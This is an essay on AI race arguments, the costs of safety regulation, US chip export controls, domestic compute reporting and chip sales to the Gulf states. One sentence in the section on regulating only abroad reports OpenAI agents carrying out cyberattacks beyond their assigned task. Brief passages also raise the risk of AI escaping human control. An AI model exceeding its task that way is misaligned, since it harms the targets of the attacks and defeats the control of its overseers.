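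In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China. If it did nothing, China would catch up. To keep its lead, the United States would have to use that time to stop China from building AGI, whether by threats, sabotage or war. Anyone who argues that the United States must get there first therefore also has to defend a plan for what it would do afterward, and politicians who talk about winning hardly ever offer one.

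Beijing can follow the same reasoning. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo warns that a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack the rival's data centres first. China might also move against Taiwan, which makes the chips that American companies depend on. This danger exists even if the advantage is imaginary, as long as both governments believe in it. By contrast, Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable.

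The first two premises are each fairly plausible if "the prize" can mean something different in each, but the argument depends on a single prize that China is racing for and that only one country can ever win. China is plainly competing for market share, which a country can lose and win back. An advantage in superintelligence might be permanent, but there is little sign that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence.

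### What safety rules cost

The evidence on how much safety rules slow AI development is mostly indirect. Testing looks cheap, with one estimate putting it at no more than a thousandth of the cost of training a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois bill on safety reports, which they probably would not have done if they expected it to severely hamper them.

Vance said in Paris that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, people should ask whether the rule serves the public or the incumbent. He cited the European Union's privacy law, which he said imposes endless compliance costs on smaller firms and has led some to block European users. His worry is reasonable for rules that apply to everyone, but a rule that covers only frontier developers would avoid most of the problem.

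How much a rule would set back the United States also depends on what it delays. Suppose a law requires a month of testing before each release. A company can train its next model during that month, so every release comes a month late but the delays do not accumulate. Research might hardly slow down. A law that made companies get permission before training a model, or limited the computing power they could use, would slow research. Accelerationists have a much stronger case against the second kind of law, but they tend to use the same argument against both.

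Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, tests the idea that a country should give up safety oversight in order to win. A law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, Gilad Abiri does not dispute that AI raises real national security problems. He asks whether deregulation solves them, and he rejects three things that its supporters promise:

- **A lasting lead.** The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so speed bought by deregulation soon loses its value.
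- **Faster innovation.** Companies say that well-designed rules streamline their work, and investors dislike uncertainty about who will be liable when something goes wrong.
- **Greater security.** Models without safeguards help foreign governments to spread propaganda. Later they could help small groups to make biological weapons, and a hurried race could end with AGI that nobody controls.

Each country that deregulates exposes the others to these dangers as well as itself, which is why Abiri calls the result mutually assured deregulation.

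His point about security is the strongest of the three. A dangerous model made in California can harm Americans as easily as one made in Hangzhou, and deregulation makes the Californian one more likely. His evidence on innovation is weaker because much of it concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, but falling a few months behind may matter less to a factory than to an AI developer. A hawk can also use the shrinking gap to argue that if leads disappear within months, the United States must keep moving quickly to stay ahead.

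Rules might even help the United States if the competition is for market share. Navrina Singh, whose company Credo AI sells tools for AI governance, told the Axios event that the United States would falter against China if businesses and consumers did not trust its safety framework. Americans don't have much trust in AI so far. Axios cites a University of Pennsylvania poll in which only 17 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade.

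### Whether a Chinese victory would be worse

Hawks predict the effects of a Chinese victory from what the Chinese state already does. Vance told the Paris summit that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, military intelligence and propaganda, and that working with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". A government that already censors and watches its people on a large scale could do both far more thoroughly with superintelligence.

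Critics of this premise don't need to admire the Chinese government. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, another LessWrong essay, describes how any regime could use AI to entrench itself through automated surveillance and armed drones and robots. Some people fear that China will do this, and others fear that the United States will, either under an existing government or after a coup. A hawk can reply that American voters can remove a government that abuses its power. That is a real difference, but it would protect people only as long as a government armed with superintelligence kept holding fair elections.

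Cruz's claim that the winner's values will dominate AI also depends on the winner controlling its AI. If the winner loses control, then in Rendall and colleagues' terms the superintelligence itself might end up on top, and American values would count for no more than Chinese ones. Anyone arguing for cutting precautions therefore cannot assume that those precautions are unnecessary.

The last two premises need to be weighed together, and the scale from the race model makes that possible. As before, a safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe 0 and a safe win by the rival 1 − e, where e is now American enmity. Let C be the chance of a catastrophe and V the chance of a safe Chinese victory. Americans can then expect an outcome worth

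1 − C − eV.

A safety rule is worth having if it lowers the chance of catastrophe, C, by more than e times the amount it raises the chance of a Chinese victory, V, where e is how bad that victory would be relative to a catastrophe. Suppose Americans think a Chinese victory would be half as bad as a catastrophe, so e is 0.5, and a rule raises the chance of that victory by two percentage points. The rule is worth having if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one point. If they think a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, the rule has to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than two points.

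These numbers are invented, but they show that hatred of the Chinese government does not by itself decide whether the United States should slow down. Even someone with e at 1 should accept a rule that makes catastrophe much less likely and hardly slows anyone down. The hawk's best reply is about accidents rather than values. Chinese developers may be less careful, so a rule that helps them win could also raise C.

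### Who profits from the race story

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. He was testifying about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. An article in Transformer presents this as an early case of a company using China to head off regulation. The article draws on a 2026 study of the industry's lobbying by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, one of whom wrote the article.

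The study found companies using the same argument to support many different requests. Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing, would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell AI to the armed forces, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts.

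Companies have also used China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China falls further behind, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Samm Sacks said of Washington, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has found that the idea of a race with China is used to argue against antitrust and privacy rules and for government support of AI. Its *AI Arms Race 2.0* adds that the idea may win American companies the patronage of other governments as well as their own.

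People worried about catastrophe also helped spread the story. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks, supported the think tanks CSET and RAND, which Transformer says helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on chips and China. The article discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

Hawks reply that the threat is real whoever profits from naming it. Their logic is sound, since a company can make money from a true claim. The lobbying research explains why companies repeat this claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Lobbying also doesn't account for the whole China argument. Moolenaar wants to block sales that Nvidia badly wants to make, and some critics of the race story accept part of it. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin grants that the competition and the risks are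 both real, though he thinks that going as fast as possible while denying China technology could turn out worse than the threat.

The research does justify checking whether each favour a company asks for would affect China. Better protection against theft of models obviously would, but it is harder to see how leaving Facebook unregulated after a privacy scandal kept the United States ahead of the Chinese army.

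### The White House Accord

The administration's alternative to binding rules is a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

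The accord casts doubt on the claim that safety rules would make the United States lose the race. Six companies, several of which build frontier models, have promised outside audits, so they presumably think they can undergo them without falling behind. A law requiring the same audits would add little burden for a company that keeps its promise.

An accelerationist can answer that this flexibility is an advantage, because a company can drop a voluntary control as soon as it proves useless, whereas Congress may take years to amend a bad law. But a company can also drop a useful control because a competitor is catching up, which is when developers in the race model take the fewest precautions.

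## Chip controls abroad and compute oversight at home

An American company needs a federal licence to sell a few thousand AI chips to a data centre in Malaysia, and it can face penalties if it ignores signs that the chips will serve a Chinese company. American companies that build frontier models have at most promised outside audits, and no court can enforce those promises. Many hawks are content with this difference, but most safety advocates think the federal government should also know what is happening in data centres in Texas and Virginia.

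### Why governments can regulate compute

Training a model takes data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but compute requires chips, which somebody has to manufacture, ship, install and power. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A government with influence over these few companies can affect the world's chip supply.

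Compute is also easy to measure. The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If it achieves 40 per cent of that, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. Officials who know how many chips a company has can therefore estimate the largest model it could train, though not whether the model would be dangerous.

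The same tools can apply to foreigners or to Americans:

| Tool | Use abroad | Use at home |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Permission to export chips | Permission to train a very large model |
| Customer check | Whether a foreign data centre serves Chinese companies | Who rents large amounts of compute from American cloud providers |
| Location check | Whether exported chips have moved to China | Where the largest clusters of chips are |
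| Report | What a seller has shipped, and to whom | Which companies are training very large models |

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending a message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can also cause delays.

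### Renting chips from abroad

For years, export controls focused more on where chips went than on who used them remotely. In October 2023 the Commerce Department restricted the export of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. That rule did not expressly mention renting, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them in a neighbouring country, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top chip importers.

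The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, tried to close this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide a Chinese company with a significant amount of computing power. TechCrunch calculated that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same applies to companies from Macau and from 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. Data centres that already rent out more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies,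 are exempt.

BIS can approve rentals above the threshold and will judge applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it adopted in 2023 for shipments of advanced chips to China itself. It could therefore approve the arrangement that *Export Controls Are AI Safety* proposed, in which Chinese companies rent compute that American providers monitor. The threshold also applies separately to each data centre, or to each group of data centres that share their work, so a Chinese company might rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites without triggering it. That would be a poor way to train one large model but could work well for running many copies of a smaller one.

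The rule's legal basis is uncertain. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it clearer authority, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls that position contestable. These doubts strengthen Moolenaar's argument for writing the controls into a statute.

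In its announcement, BIS (2026) attributed the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so BIS may not have written any of it. WilmerHale takes the attribution as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier helped persuade Trump to sign an order on domestic oversight of new models, so at least one senior official seems willing to regulate both abroad and at home.

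### One order, two buyers

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 2,000 H200 chips for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. The order goes through these steps:

1. The seller applies for a licence, because BIS considers Malaysia one of five countries with a high risk of chips being passed on to forbidden users. The others are Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS weighs American national security, the quality of the country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement.
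2. The seller asks who will use the chips. The data centre has to provide records of the checks it makes on its customers, including whether anyone in China or another restricted country owns or controls them. If it won't, the seller is presumptively aware of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns.
3. If a Chinese company will get more than the threshold amount of compute, that use needs a licence too. Going through a middleman does not help. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the requirement also covers compute used to train or supply models for Chinese companies.
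4. The obligations continue after delivery. If the data centre later starts renting more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company, it needs a licence even though the chips have not moved.

If an American company owned the Malaysian data centre, the seller could skip the licence in the first step and send BIS a monthly report instead. The report would list the parties and their parent companies, along with the chips' type, number, computing power and destination. The limits on serving Chinese companies would still apply.

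A Texan company ordering the same 2,000 chips for a data centre outside Dallas would need no export licence, because nothing is being exported. It would also have no general federal duty to register the cluster, identify its customers or report what they train. Even if it used every chip to train one model, it would need about four years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier models, so it would probably never reach it.

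The Texan company might be able to rent the chips to a Chinese company. The new licence requirement applies when chips go to a foreign country or change use within one, so it appears not to cover rentals inside the United States. Other restrictions still apply. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a May 2025 policy that treats training a model for a Chinese company, wherever the data centre is, as a warning sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. But a warning sign is weaker than a licence requirement, so China hawks have as much reason as anyone to want that gap closed.

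### The rise and fall of domestic reporting

The federal government briefly collected information about large training runs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, had to report its location and total computing power.

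The reporting rules did not stop companies from training models. A company could file its report and carry on, and the thresholds were so high that only a handful of companies were likely to meet them.

Biden's order also required the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreigners who used their services to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024 the department proposed that providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers. That proposal drew on an order Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term, which was meant to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers. In September 2024 BIS proposed quarterly reports from the developers and cluster owners that Biden's order covered. Neither proposal was final when Trump returned to office.

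Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised this in their platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation. Biden had based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents broad powers over industry, and critics thought he had stretched an emergency law to cover routine oversight. Congress had never written the duty into law, so Trump could end it without Congress.

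States have filled part of the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers above it must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect in January 2027. Both laws regulate model developers, and neither requires cluster owners to register their clusters. SB 1047, the California bill that Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against, would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a very large model, and to be able to shut those customers' models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

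Even under Biden, the federal government paid attention to much smaller amounts of compute abroad than at home. Biden's domestic cluster threshold was about 130 times the amount of compute that now triggers a licence when a Chinese company rents it in a third country. That rented amount would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. Some of the difference makes sense, because BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from running advanced models as well as training them, and running a model takes far fewer chips. But it is hard to explain the whole difference by how dangerous the resulting AI would be.

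A later president might be able to restore the reporting duty. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Defense Production Act through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. Some House members want a proper statute. Lau and colleagues report that Democrat Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill she wrote with Republican Jay Obernolte. Her new version would expand safety incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

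### The case for regulating only abroad

Hawks who favour strict controls abroad and few duties at home could argue as follows:

1. The main danger is that the Chinese state will use advanced AI against the United States.
2. American companies do not pose that danger, and American courts can deal with them if they break the law.
3. Restricting compute abroad slows China, but regulating it at home slows the United States.
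4. The government should therefore concentrate on compute abroad.

The November rule fits this reasoning. BIS justifies it by listing deliberate acts that hostile governments might commit with advanced AI, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, spying, disrupting computer networks and spreading disinformation.

Safety advocates object mainly to the second premise. They argue that a dangerous model is dangerous wherever it was trained, and that a company can build one without wishing the country harm. OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, although OpenAI is an American company and nobody there had ordered the attacks. Courts can impose damages afterwards, but that would help little if a model helped to start an epidemic or escaped human control.

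The American lead strengthens this objection. If the United States is ahead, the first model that people cannot control will probably be American, and export controls will not apply to it. A government that relies on export controls could know a good deal about who is renting 800 chips in Malaysia but not learn about the dangerous model until the press reports on it.

The third premise is a much stronger argument against requiring permission for training runs than against requiring reports of them. Biden's order required only reports, so the claim that it slowed the United States is weak.

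A hawk could answer that reporting is a first step towards harsher controls, since a government that has a list of the largest clusters can later order their owners to stop. This suspicion has some basis, because safety advocates who want an international halt would need such a list to enforce it. The list would also interest Chinese spies, since it would show where the most valuable models were and perhaps how well their owners guarded them. Neither objection seems decisive. Congress could limit what officials may do with the information, and the government already keeps more sensitive secrets than the locations of large data centers. But safety advocates who say they only want transparency should expect hawks to ask whether further controls would follow.

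Reporting has limits too. Developers keep getting better results from the same amount of compute, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may eventually be as dangerous as one above that threshold is today. These gains weaken export controls in a similar way. A report also does nothing unless an official understands it and is willing to act, and Trump has called fears about AI safety a hoax.

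The hawk's argument is most persuasive against domestic safety requirements, which have no direct effect on China. It doesn't work against identifying the customers of American cloud providers. If Chinese companies should not rent powerful chips in Malaysia, they presumably should not rent them in Texas either. Trump's 2021 order also shows that customer checks can come from people who aren't worried about losing control of AI.

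### Who holds which view

The sponsors of the chip bills now before Congress publicly support export controls. So does Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. After records showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, he said in a Fox News interview, "We are arming China by selling these chips," according to Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Supporting chip controls does not commit any of these politicians to a view on domestic oversight.

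Senator Josh Hawley is an exception to this pattern. He proposed to forbid joint AI research with China, but in September 2025 he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal also introduced a bill to make developers submit their most advanced models to a federal testing programme before release. The bill used the 10^26-operation threshold from the Biden order that Trump had revoked eight months earlier. Hawley sees large American technology companies as a threat in their own right, so he does not accept the second premise of the hawks' argument.

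Safety advocates commonly want both kinds of regulation. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act and recently co-founded a group that wants stronger AI regulation and tighter export restrictions. He said in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* that he hoped the Nvidia scandal would be "the final nail in the coffin" for supporters of what he called a disastrous policy on chip exports. Anthropic also supports chip controls and backed SB 53.

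Accelerationists oppose both chip controls and compute oversight. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman argues that new controls would repeat a mistake he voted for in 1998, when Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising that fact. He thinks the same thing is happening with chips, and cites Huawei's AI chip shipments in China, which rose from more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, especially for customers in friendly countries who could buy elsewhere. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence, because China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 export controls and would probably have kept building one even if Nvidia had been free to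 sell it everything.

### The chip provisions in the defence bill

The former congressman was objecting to three measures in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The version the House passed on 22 July does not include them.

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips. According to Lau and colleagues, a revised draft would bar China for good from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, which would settle much of the doubt about BIS's authority.
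- **The Chip Security Act** is aimed at smuggling and would require some exported chips to have a means of checking their location.
- **The MATCH Act** would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

All three address China's access to technology, and none would require an American developer to report a training run. The Chip Security Act might still matter to safety advocates, because if Nvidia built location checks into every chip it made, a later government could use them to find large clusters in the United States or to help verify a treaty. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", and companies fear that foreign customers will avoid chips that an American agency can track. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has nevertheless begun to require some overseas cloud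 providers to verify where its chips are. This suggests that location checks are feasible for at least some customers, though it doesn't prove that a legal requirement would be harmless.

The White House has taken part in the negotiations without endorsing the bills. According to The Korea Times, it added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act and gave technical comments on the MATCH Act. Beijing has denounced all three measures. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described their inclusion in the defence bill in July as a new escalation.

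The bill's progress has had little to do with chips. Senate Democrats blocked debate on it in July because of Trump's military actions against Iran and the overall level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Those disputes may help the chip provisions. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants more defence spending and money for the Iran war, so he will have to sign almost anything the bill contains.

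As of 3 December 2026, Congress had not settled a final text for the measures. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple passing at up to 65 per cent. He expected a bargain in which lawmakers got more control over chip exports and Trump kept Huang at Nvidia. If the outgoing Congress does not finish by 3 January, the bills will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

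## Selling American AI chips to the Gulf states

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) want to host some of the largest AI data centres outside the United States, and they need American chips to fill them. Both are American partners, so hawks cannot oppose the sales on the grounds that the buyer is an enemy. But they also do business with China, and members of their ruling families control the companies that would buy many of the chips.

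### The diffusion rule

A week before President Biden left office, BIS published the diffusion rule, the set of worldwide chip limits that Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi supported. It sorted countries into three tiers, as Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* explains. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, were exempt from the limits. Adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy the chips at all. About 120 other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, could buy them only up to a cap.

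For most of these countries, the cap equalled about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. Small orders did not count towards the cap, and companies that met American security standards could apply for much larger allowances. An American cloud company could get general permission to build in middle-tier countries, but it had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one of those countries.

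The rule also limited exports of model weights (an AI model's trained parameters) and set security requirements for storing advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. By then, key members of the Biden administration had grown concerned about AGI, Transformer reports, and many in Washington believed that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Anyone who believed that had good reason to keep the largest clusters in the United States and a few allied countries.

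Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and told its officials not to enforce it. In July 2026 the regulations still required a licence to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). But BIS was enforcing the requirement only for certain countries, and for companies based in Macau or in countries under American arms embargoes.

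### The agreements of May 2025

Trump landed in Riyadh on the day BIS withdrew the rule. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had just launched Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, with himself as chairman. Nvidia planned to supply Humain with hundreds of thousands of chips over five years, starting with 18,000 Blackwells, for data centres drawing up to 500 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

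The Emirati plan was ten times as large. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with a first phase of 1 gigawatt. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building that phase, Stargate UAE, for OpenAI. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for American technology.

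Six months later, the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a type of Blackwell chip, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Humain expects its newest Blackwell systems to draw about 2.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 35,000 chips would need roughly 80 megawatts, less than 2 per cent of the power planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. Even so, they could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about 33 days if each chip is two and a half times as fast as an H100 and achieves 40 per cent of its top speed.

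The UAE has since gained much freer access to American chips than Saudi Arabia, which relies on a licence that Washington can revoke. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed the UAE in a group of close allies and let three kinds of buyers there obtain advanced chips without a licence: government agencies, including the armed forces; the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42; and eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Other Emirati companies still need licences. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's defence partnership with the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

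Companies have built much less than they have announced. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, but in late October it was unclear how far construction had progressed, and everything beyond the first gigawatt was still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). After Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, Emirati officials began planning to split the rest of the campus into a network of smaller sites, some of them underground. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

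In October 2026, Humain signed another deal with Nvidia for about 27,000 chips. The company expected to start installing 6,000 of them before the end of the year. The other 21,000 depend on final agreements and would not arrive until mid-2027. It is unclear how many of the chips licensed in 2025 either company has received.

### The dispute among hawks

Hawks were already arguing about the Gulf under Biden. Microsoft had agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, and national security officials were reviewing the licences that the deal needed. In October 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a commentary on the dispute, *A Fight Among China Hawks Could Imperil U.S. AI Dominance*. It sided with the faction led by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, which believed that the United States had to share AI technology with foreign partners to keep China from dominating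 the field. The diffusion rule, which Raimondo's department issued three months later, looks like a compromise, since it allowed sales to the Gulf but capped them.

The case for selling goes roughly like this:

1. Countries that want AI data centres will buy them from somebody.
2. If American companies cannot supply them, Huawei and other Chinese companies will.
3. Replacing a country's AI systems is expensive, so the first supplier tends to keep the customer.
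4. The United States should therefore sell early and ask its partners to give up Chinese technology in return.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks have made versions of this argument. They want to export chips, data storage and models together as what they call the American AI technology stack. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes a split within the White House between their camp and national security experts. Some people outside that camp share its fear of Chinese suppliers. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, warned of a "Huawei model on steroids", in which poorer countries come to depend on Chinese systems that don't work with American ones.

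The second premise is weakest for the largest clusters. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) points out that no competitor yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training. A Gulf government that carried out a threat to build a huge training cluster with Huawei would therefore get a much worse one. The threat is more believable for running models that others have trained, especially since Chinese companies often offer the infrastructure free or cheaply.

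There is mixed evidence on whether American chip sales push Huawei out of the Gulf. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that G42 has divested from Huawei. The UAE also promised to cut its AI ties with China, though Emirati state funds still invest there. Huawei Cloud has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023 and was still there after Washington approved chip sales. Selling chips gives Washington something to bargain with, but buyers don't automatically drop Huawei.

 

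Buyers also know that sellers want them to become dependent. When Lutnick said that chip sales would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, Beijing told them to stop buying the chips. Gulf governments are friendlier, but Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that his country's goal was "strategic autonomy".

Security hawks worry first that China will get the chips or access to them. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit. The best-known recent example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has bought more than $4.8 billion of advanced Nvidia chips since June 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Trump’s commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*. American authorities suspect it of smuggling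 some to China. That doesn't show that G42 or Humain would do the same. Large clusters are also easier to inspect than scattered shipments, because an inspector can count the racks. But counting racks doesn't reveal who is renting them, which is why remote access matters so much in the Gulf.

The other objection is that the deals would move strategic American capacity offshore. In a March 2026 speech, House Speaker Mike Johnson urged technology companies to keep data centres and chips in the United States (Fortune, 2026). Supporters of the Gulf deals answer that America is short of electricity. Projects with a combined capacity of about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid, while the UAE can plan power stations and data centres together. The UAE has also promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

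### What worries safety advocates

A safety advocate could object to the deals even if nothing leaked to China. To run a model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to load the model's weights onto chips there, and a thief needs to copy those weights only once. The diffusion rule would have set general conditions for sending the most powerful closed models abroad. Without it, their protection depends more on the developer and on terms that officials set case by case.

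The deals also give autocratic governments access to compute. The July rule lets the Emirati armed forces receive advanced chips without a licence, and Emirati citizens cannot vote out a government that uses AI to watch or control them. Many hawks accept this because the UAE sides with the United States. People who worry about any small group using AI to entrench itself have less reason to accept it.

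More large clusters would also complicate any later agreement to limit AI. If the United States and China agreed to restrict large training runs, they would need the UAE and Saudi Arabia to comply too. A country also needs skilled researchers to become a frontier developer, but the chips licensed to G42 alone could handle a training run large enough for California's law to cover.

Finally, Gulf electricity and money could speed up AI everywhere. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. How much the new data centres add to the world's computing capacity depends on whether chips or electricity are in shorter supply. If chips are, each one installed in Abu Dhabi is one fewer in the United States, so the deals move capacity offshore without adding much to the total. In that case, the hawks' complaint about offshoring is strongest and the safety advocates' complaint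 about speed is weakest. If electricity is in shorter supply, the chips might otherwise have waited for power, so the deals make AI development faster.

The sales also have safety benefits, because approving them gives American officials a chance to demand security measures and reports that they could not demand of a buyer using Huawei chips. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* makes a similar case for monitored rentals to Chinese companies. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls on China, has accepted investment from the Gulf fund MGX, which co-led a $30 billion funding round for the company in February 2026.

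### Who would control a cluster in a crisis

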